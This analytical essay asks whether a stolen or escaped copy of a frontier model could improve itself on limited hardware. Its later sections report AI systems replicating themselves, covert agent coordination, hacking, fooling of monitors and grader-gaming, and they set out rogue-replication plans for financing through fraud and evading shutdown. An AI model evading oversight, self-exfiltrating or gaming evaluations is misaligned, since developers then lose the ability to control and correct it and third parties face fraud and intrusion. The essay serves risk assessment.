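The growth equation with L = CA applies when AI does all the research. For now, people still do some of it, and a better model makes them more productive without replacing them. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this partial feedback loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

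They work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. In their basic model, efficiency affects the speed of discovery directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. It also does so indirectly, because more efficient methods produce more capable models, which help with research. Progress accelerates by itself if the total elasticity is above 1:

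direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

In the growth equation, which is a special case, the direct effect is 1−β and the indirect effect is λ. They add up to the exponent 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a requirement that the product of three numbers be larger than 1. The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is essentially Eth and Davidson's r. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, laboratories' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have all roughly tripled each year.

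They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has raised the score by roughly 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so the second number is 6.5.

The last number is how much research effort rises for each extra ECI point, and it must be at least 15 per cent, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Gaining one point takes about one-sixth more efficiency, or 0.15 in natural logarithms. With a return to research of 1, steady progress requires research effort to grow in the same proportion as efficiency. If a model that is one point better adds that much effort, the laboratory can keep up the pace without more people or chips, and if it adds more, progress speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have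 to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

Each point has added an estimated 9 per cent to engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear boost at that time. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point. The gain over the same period would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

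Both percentages are very uncertain. The fourfold gain comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people work, but research effort includes the chips used for experiments, and faster coding doesn't make those more productive. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In an argument summarised in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from this figure and infers that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only about 4 per cent a point.

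However, 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the benefit from each point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, presumably because the agents had become useful enough to justify it.

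The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table repeats the calculation with other published estimates, keeping the other inputs the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 42 per cent |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the estimate used above | 15 per cent |
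| 10 times | All methods, the highest estimate | 7 per cent |

Nine per cent would be enough under the highest estimate but far too little under the lowest, which is probably closest to the situation of someone with few chips. So the calibration shows that staff reports of big gains from AI are not enough to establish that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. It doesn't show that such acceleration is far away, even for a large laboratory.

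It also helps to explain why Eth and Davidson can sound more optimistic about an explosion than Cunningham and colleagues while using similar evidence. The two papers differ mostly on whether people are still needed. Under full automation, the second and third numbers multiply to 1, because AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency. At 9 per cent a point, they multiply to about 0.6.

Spending more on the same model may not help much. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's tests with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1 per cent speed-up by human contributors costs about $2,500 in labour. The AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, but if it is typical, a fixed copy would soon run out of improvements it could find, and further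 progress would depend on each round producing a more capable model.

A large company can also sustain improvement by using revenue from better models to buy more chips. Holding compute fixed rules this out, so the condition above understates how fast a company's progress could accelerate in practice.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two months after Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration, which did not find an acceleration, OpenAI released data that at first appear to show one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in a post how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Researchers call the prediction error the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

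*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) to which Cunningham also contributed, fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code and measured loss as log-perplexity. This fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

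Few people expected anything like a sevenfold change so soon. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters about the growth of effective compute, which combines compute with efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the forecasters gave 8 per cent. The new data are about loss, which is a different quantity, so they don't settle that forecast.

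They don't settle the third premise either, because OpenAI's compute wasn't fixed. Loss falls when a developer uses more training compute, even if its methods stay the same. Cotra and Denain plot loss against release dates. Testing the premise would require knowing how much compute each model used, whether the loss for a given amount of compute was falling faster, and how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

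In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) explains the bend without self-improvement. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied the methods from that research to increasingly large training runs, since it already had the chips. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another large run, which outside estimates put at three to four months.

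This seems a better default explanation than an AI feedback loop, because it fits the timing and relies on things that were already publicly known. AI could still have contributed, since Codex helped with ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra and may well have helped OpenAI catch up faster. But if catching up was the main cause, the steep decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips, whereas a feedback loop would keep it going. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

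Loss also misses a large part of what makes models capable, because it measures the model before reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

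The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a further argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has sped up only once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's jump, which many people attribute to coding agents, may simply reflect its later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to doubt that the capability scores show a feedback loop, but it can't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't involve reinforcement learning.

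## Whether AI research can go on without large experiments

The growth equation includes chips only as hardware for running AI workers, but laboratories also need chips for experiments. The fourth premise of the one-copy argument is that research can go on without large experiments.

AI companies spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of it paid for final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. The share for final runs was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the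 arithmetic than of the spending, because they lose more chip time to waiting, debugging and failed jobs.

The table shows how many test runs different holders could complete in a year if their chips did nothing else. It uses the earlier guess that training Kimi K3 took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Chips (B300) | Runs with 1/1,000 of K3's training compute | Runs with 1/100 | Full-size runs |
|---|---|---|---|
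| 8 | 12 | 1 | 1/80 |
| 1,600 | 2,400 | 240 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 150,000 | 15,000 | 150 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with roughly half of its compute that year going to research and development. Half of that capacity is nearly 50,000 times the capacity of the eight-chip server. A thief with one server would therefore have to get reliable results from very small tests, or make up for the missing tests with extra thinking.

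### How far labour can stand in for chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose a farmer can hire workers to clear weeds or use weedkiller. If wages double relative to the price of weedkiller and the farmer then uses four times as much weedkiller per worker, σ is 2. A delivery firm needs one driver for each van whatever drivers cost, so its σ is 0, and it gains nothing by hiring an eleventh driver for ten vans.

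When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and output has a ceiling however much there is of the plentiful input. The usual formula is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is labour and α is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output cannot exceed K × α^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for a laboratory that keeps its current chips and adds unlimited AI labour, with α set to one-half.

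| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Most estimates for other industries fall within this table's range. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that, if AI research were similar, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold.

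The ceiling is proportional to K, so it is low for anyone with few chips. If σ is 0.83 and a thief has one ten-thousandth of a laboratory's chips, even an unlimited number of brilliant instances would produce only 0.3 per cent of the laboratory's current research output. A real thief would start with few instances, but the shortage of experiments would get worse as better software allowed the same chips to run more instances.

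### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of renting chips and the laboratory's compute use. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If the laboratories responded by buying disproportionately more compute per researcher, that would suggest they could use one in place of the other.

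The first calculation gave this result, with a σ of 2.58. At that value, if pay doubles relative to chip prices, a laboratory uses six times as much compute per researcher.

However, laboratories also used cheap chips to train bigger models, and an experiment on a bigger model takes more compute. In a second calculation, Whitfill and Wu counted only experiments near the size of each laboratory's leading models, dividing research compute by training compute to get the number. The price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. This calculation put σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments can't substitute for each other at all.

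The two results have very different consequences for a copy that can do all of a researcher's work on fixed hardware. In the notation of the growth equation, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
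| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as if experiments needed no compute. The condition is stricter if σ is exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the rest, the return to research, λ/β, has to be above 3 instead of above 1. Eth and Davidson's range was 1 to 4 before they adjusted it for the growth of compute, so only the part above 3 would be enough.

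If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate of σ is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and applied it to every laboratory in every year. In the second calculation, each laboratory therefore always has enough compute for a third of a full-size experiment. Once the calculation holds training compute constant, research compute can't vary either, and the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

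Wu's later work with Denain implies a very different ratio, with about nine dollars going to experiments and other research for every dollar spent on final runs. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the spending is labeled. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's reported costs for 2024 were $3 billion for compute "to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and that the meaning of this split isn't entirely clear. The $3 billion could include a lot of experimental training. If the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, using the wrong one wouldn't change the estimate of σ, because it would multiply all of a laboratory's observations by the same number. If the true ratio changed as models grew, the estimate could be far off. Denain and Wu cover only about a year for each company, so their figures can't show whether the ratio changed.

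The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. A value below 1 means complements rather than substitutes, but this change may make less difference than it seems to. If α is one-half, a laboratory with a σ of 0.89 could still go about 300 times as fast as today. The second estimate stays below 1 in all the checks, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

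### Gains that grow with scale

In a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson writes that a key question in the debate about a software explosion is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. A method that looks unremarkable on a few machines may be very valuable on thousands.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence of this in the history of pretraining. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights. They compared a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of loss. After adding published estimates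 for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, they estimated that pretraining at this small scale had become about 76 times as efficient.

Spread over eleven years, those totals give the yearly gains quoted earlier, about 2.5-fold at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. To reach a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain the team could reconstruct.

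The other changes helped about as much at one scale as at another, but most of their gains were small, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold. If a copy collected many small improvements on one server, their combined gain would probably be smaller than separate tests of each one suggested.

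Small experiments can mislead researchers about how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a rule to fairly small training runs, and it assigned too little data to large models. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, so the mistake was hard to detect from those runs. Later researchers attributed the mistake partly to the small size of the runs and partly to errors in method, such as leaving some of the weights out of the count.

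Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods might do worse in small runs and better in large ones. A holder with few chips would discard such a method after the first test. The transformer, by contrast, was already well ahead in small models.

But the 352-fold figure comes from small runs too. The team measured how fast each design improved across several small sizes, then extrapolated to compute budgets thousands of times larger, without training anything at the scale of 2023. They accept that better tuning might have made the LSTM improve faster. If this kind of extrapolation is reliable, a thief can also use it, by testing each idea at several sizes and choosing the one whose advantage grows fastest. Otherwise, the evidence that progress depends so heavily on scale is much weaker.

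### What researchers have managed with few chips

Many important AI discoveries needed little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original research used. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

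The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the rented server could do in an hour and a half. So a thief could easily run the experiments behind the transformer, the change that contributed most to efficiency in Gundlach's study. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out part of a transformer's arithmetic, would take the server a day.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced an innovation, so the totals leave out failed ideas and most of the later work showing that a method still helped in large models. The compute used for innovations has also risen about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that used almost none. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the server more than four years. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use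 less compute, so the trend may reflect the compute available to them more than the compute they needed.

Forethought argues from history that the need for large experiments won't hold back AI research. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can now run fewer experiments near the size of the leading models. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is a good reason to doubt that research needs a fixed number of full-size tests. The argument is weaker for someone with a fixed number of chips, because some of the measured progress may have come from using the transformer at ever larger scales, which they couldn't do.

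Experiments also get cheaper as software improves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to research then grow together. With N for the number of AI workers at the start and F for research effort, which doubles when both inputs double, the growth equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) F(AK, AN)^λ = δ A^(1+λ−β) F(K, N)^λ

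Growth then accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, even if σ is zero. This no longer holds if the experiments have to use models about as capable as the best ones. An experiment on next year's more capable model might need as much compute as one on this year's, which would cancel the saving. A holder that studies only models of fixed capability avoids this problem, at least for a while, but what it learns may not help it build a better model.

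Better researchers might also need fewer tests. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The median answer was six times, but these are only eight guesses, and none of the eight has worked with such a team. There is more direct evidence that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of AI research decisions, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Good choices reduce the number of experiments needed, but the comparison doesn't measure by how much.

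MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from the leading companies' publications and models, but they still used far more compute on other research than on final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that borrowing ideas doesn't eliminate the need for experiments. A thief who stole a laboratory's notes as well as its weights would need fewer experiments, because the notes would also record what failed, but would still have to make the methods work on different hardware.

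Theory can replace some training runs entirely. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list used negligible compute, many of them because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result. The model is then mathematically certain to be just as good, so the researcher only has to check the speed. Testing some of these innovations still takes a lot of hardware for a short time. The test of ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, used machines with more than twice the server's rated speed. Methods of this kind make training more efficient, but researchers can't use them to find out whether a new design will learn better.

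Forethought points out that labour could in principle replace compute completely, because enough AI workers could do a neural network's arithmetic themselves, but it offers this only as a toy example. On a fixed set of chips this would be very wasteful, since K3 performs about 200 billion operations to write one token and would need at least one token to write down the result of one multiplication.

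Forethought thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. The estimate relies heavily on the judgement that unlimited superhuman researchers could surely speed up a laboratory more than tenfold. That seems plausible for a laboratory with hundreds of thousands of chips, which could run many more small experiments and stop bad ones early. It is much less plausible for a thief who has enough compute for a dozen runs a year at a thousandth of full scale.

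### An experiment that could settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive with human teams, they propose using AI agents. A laboratory could, for example, set teams of 10 and 1,000 instances to work on the same problem, giving some teams of each size eight chips for experiments and others 800. The instances would have to run on separate hardware. If the larger teams did much better even with eight chips, labour would be making up for missing experiments. If they did better only with 800, that would be evidence against the fourth premise.

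A cheaper version would ask managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who choose between researchers and compute every month.

A trial with randomly assigned budgets would measure σ, but it wouldn't show whether the discoveries still help in large models. To find out, the laboratory would have to train a large model with each of the best ideas from the eight-chip and 800-chip teams and see whether the eight-chip teams had picked the right ones. Comparing just two ideas at K3's size would take 1,600 chips about ten months, so only a large company or a state could do it.

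## Whether a copy outside its developer could get and keep the hardware

How far a copy could improve itself depends heavily on its holder's hardware. The fifth premise of the one-copy argument is that the holder can keep and enlarge that hardware, and the sixth is that better-equipped rivals don't make the gains irrelevant. Both depend on whether the holder is a state with its own data centres, a criminal group that has to pay for its chips, or a system running with no person in charge.

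### What each holder could command

Epoch AI compares stocks of different chips in H100 equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of NVIDIA's H100. The eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3 comes to about 18 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

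China has more AI compute than any other country except the United States, so it is the natural example of a state thief. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 per cent to the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That total would therefore be about 2 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI used alone and a third of what the five American developers used together. The table is based on the assumption that the government puts a quarter of this total into one project.

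| Holder | Compute (H100e) | Share of OpenAI's | Instances of K3 at once | Time to train a model of K3's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1,740,000 | 100% | 3.1 million | 7 hours |
| State with a quarter of China's compute | 500,000 | 29% | 890,000 | 26 hours |
| Anyone who can pay $310 million a year in rent | 10,000 | 0.6% | 18,000 | 8 weeks |
| Criminal group that pays $10 million a year | 320 | 0.02% | 570 | 4.6 years |
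| System on one hijacked server | 18 | 0.001% | 32 | 82 years |

The rents are based on Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour per server, and the instance counts assume 32 per server, as before. The training times assume that all the chips are in one well-connected data centre and are used for nothing else. OpenAI's training time of seven hours illustrates how many chips it has and isn't a realistic schedule.

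Nobody can evict a state from its own data centres, so the fifth premise is close to true for it. It may still struggle to add compute as fast as its rivals. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that suggest about the same growth in 2026. A state that stole OpenAI's best model in late 2025 could have run it on more than a quarter as much hardware as OpenAI had. A year later that fraction would be much smaller, unless the state's own hardware had grown as quickly.

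A criminal group that rents AI chips has to keep paying for them, and rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. If it rents at a spot price like Hyperstack's, it can also lose its servers to another customer. A group that buys chips avoids this risk, but it needs more money up front, and the police can seize its machines.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much hardware people can buy illegally. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A broker's $120 million order was so large that NVIDIA sent staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of the trade is discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. These buyers were mostly companies with premises and bank accounts, in a country where reselling the chips is legal. A gang could probably get hundreds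 of chips this way and might get thousands, but it could hardly get the hundreds of thousands that a leading laboratory uses.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

A system with no human holder can't open a bank account in its own name or sign for a delivery. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR asked whether a population of such systems could grow large anyway. It assumed that the agents already had a copy of a capable model's weights and worked through what they would have to do next: earn money, use it to get chips, run more instances, and avoid shutdown long enough to repeat the process.

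METR considered business email compromise as a source of revenue. In this fraud, someone poses as a manager or supplier and persuades staff to send a payment. METR calculated that agents with 5 per cent of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy chips through front companies, or ordinary gaming cards from shops. They could avoid shutdown by spreading over many small clusters, and after talking to experts, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these.

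METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but its researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach 10,000 H100e. Paying for that much hardware, at least, seems plausible, since it would cost about $310 million a year at Hyperstack's price. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $310 million every three days.

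Hiding the chips in hundreds of separate clusters would make them less useful for self-improvement. In theory, 10,000 H100e could train a model of K3's size in eight weeks, but only if the chips could constantly exchange data at high speed. Clusters linked by ordinary internet connections could write code, commit fraud and run small experiments, but a large training run spread across them would be far slower. Even with all the chips in one building, the final training run would be the smaller part of the work. If the agents needed as much other research compute for each final run as OpenAI did in 2024, the project would take a year and a half instead of eight weeks, and by then they could probably download a better model.

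The authorities might be able to keep such a network small even if they couldn't wipe it out. If the agents work in independent cells, no single raid can destroy them all. But each new cell means more fraud and more rented machines for investigators to find. Human hacking groups can survive for years under police pressure without running anything like a large data centre, and rogue agents might do the same.

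METR decided not to prioritize replication in its own evaluations. It was unsure whether rogue agents would become an important threat in their own right, though nothing seemed to rule them out. Human criminals can do much of the same harm with the same weights.

Others expected rogue agents to spread quickly. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario on the Alignment Forum, describes about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, most of them trying to make money. No public report shows anything close to that. Running that many instances of a model as large as K3 would take more than 3,000 servers and cost about $1.75 billion a year.

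### What tests and incidents showed in 2026

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, published what Euronews called the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI (*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, 2026). In a successful run, an agent broke into a computer without knowing its weaknesses beforehand and left a working copy of a model there, along with the agent's instructions. That copy could then attack another computer.

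The best success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81 per cent by copying the weights of Qwen, an open model, so the tests don't show whether Opus could steal its own weights from Anthropic. Palisade's summary, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reports that Qwen models copying their own weights succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time.

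The Qwen model that reached 33 per cent is also far easier to copy and run than K3. It has 27 billion weights and ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. At two bytes per weight, the file takes about seven minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection, whereas K3 takes three and a half hours and needs eight B300s to run. In one run, the Qwen model went from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, and each step took about 50 minutes. If every copy made another at that rate, there would be 10,000 copies after about eleven hours, provided there were that many poorly protected machines with a suitable chip. But 10,000 A100s amount to only 3,200 H100e, or 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, and all of them would be running a fairly small model.

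Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world is rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts worry more about criminals who use agents to automate known techniques. Palisade's results are good evidence that agents can spread between poorly secured machines, but poor evidence about how long a copy would last once somebody was looking for it.

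A system that escapes supervision could find hardware without leaving its developer's network. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, also from May, covered rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings as showing that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

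One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought current models would find it very difficult to disable or fool the monitors in the same way, because the most advanced models reason in writing when a task is hard. It also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete, or appear to complete, hard tasks. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took such extreme steps to gain lasting power.

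Two months later, OpenAI's agents got into some of its research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when agents that OpenAI had set up to work separately began leaving one another messages in a shared software service. Their activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, erasing the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access. After attacking Hugging Face, they turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert that day. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs.

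OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated and identified 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. Most had already found answers to the test they were taking. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

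The incident is useful evidence on the fifth premise, even though the agents weren't trying to preserve or improve themselves. They communicated without permission for about two months, and recovered within days from a clean-up by staff who hadn't understood what the agents were doing. Once OpenAI did understand, it could stop them because it controlled the machines. An unsupervised system inside its developer's network has more compute nearby than it could buy or steal elsewhere, but the developer can switch that compute off. A copy outside the network would be harder to wipe out, but would probably have hundreds or thousands of times less hardware.

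### Leike's argument that the owner could do it first

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that an escaped model would most likely fall behind. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to a server its owner doesn't control. Leike thought this was the key ability to test for, because owners can stop a model on their own servers but can probably never recall one that has left. He was much less worried that an escaped model would improve itself until it overtook everyone.

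To build a more capable successor, the escaped model would need a large number of chips and world-class skill in machine learning. If it had that skill, the original would have it too, and the developer could use the original for the same purpose with many more chips. Any model that could sustain self-improvement after escaping would therefore come from a developer that could already do so faster.

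Leike added that an escaped model would face alignment problems of its own if it tried to make itself smarter, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that a changed model keeps its goals. He expected it to settle for something less ambitious, such as paying its cloud bills through crime.

The argument doesn't depend on how fast self-improvement is, because a faster process would also help the owner. It is strongest when the holder is small, and weaker when the holder is a state with a quarter of China's compute.

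### Competing for chips

An escaped copy also has to get its chips in the same market as everyone else, and it can pay only what its work earns. If other people offer the same model or a better one, customers have no reason to pay the copy more. Competition pushes the price of AI work down towards what it costs a large operator, which gets more output from each chip, so a copy on one rented server would probably lose money on any job a legitimate company was willing to do.

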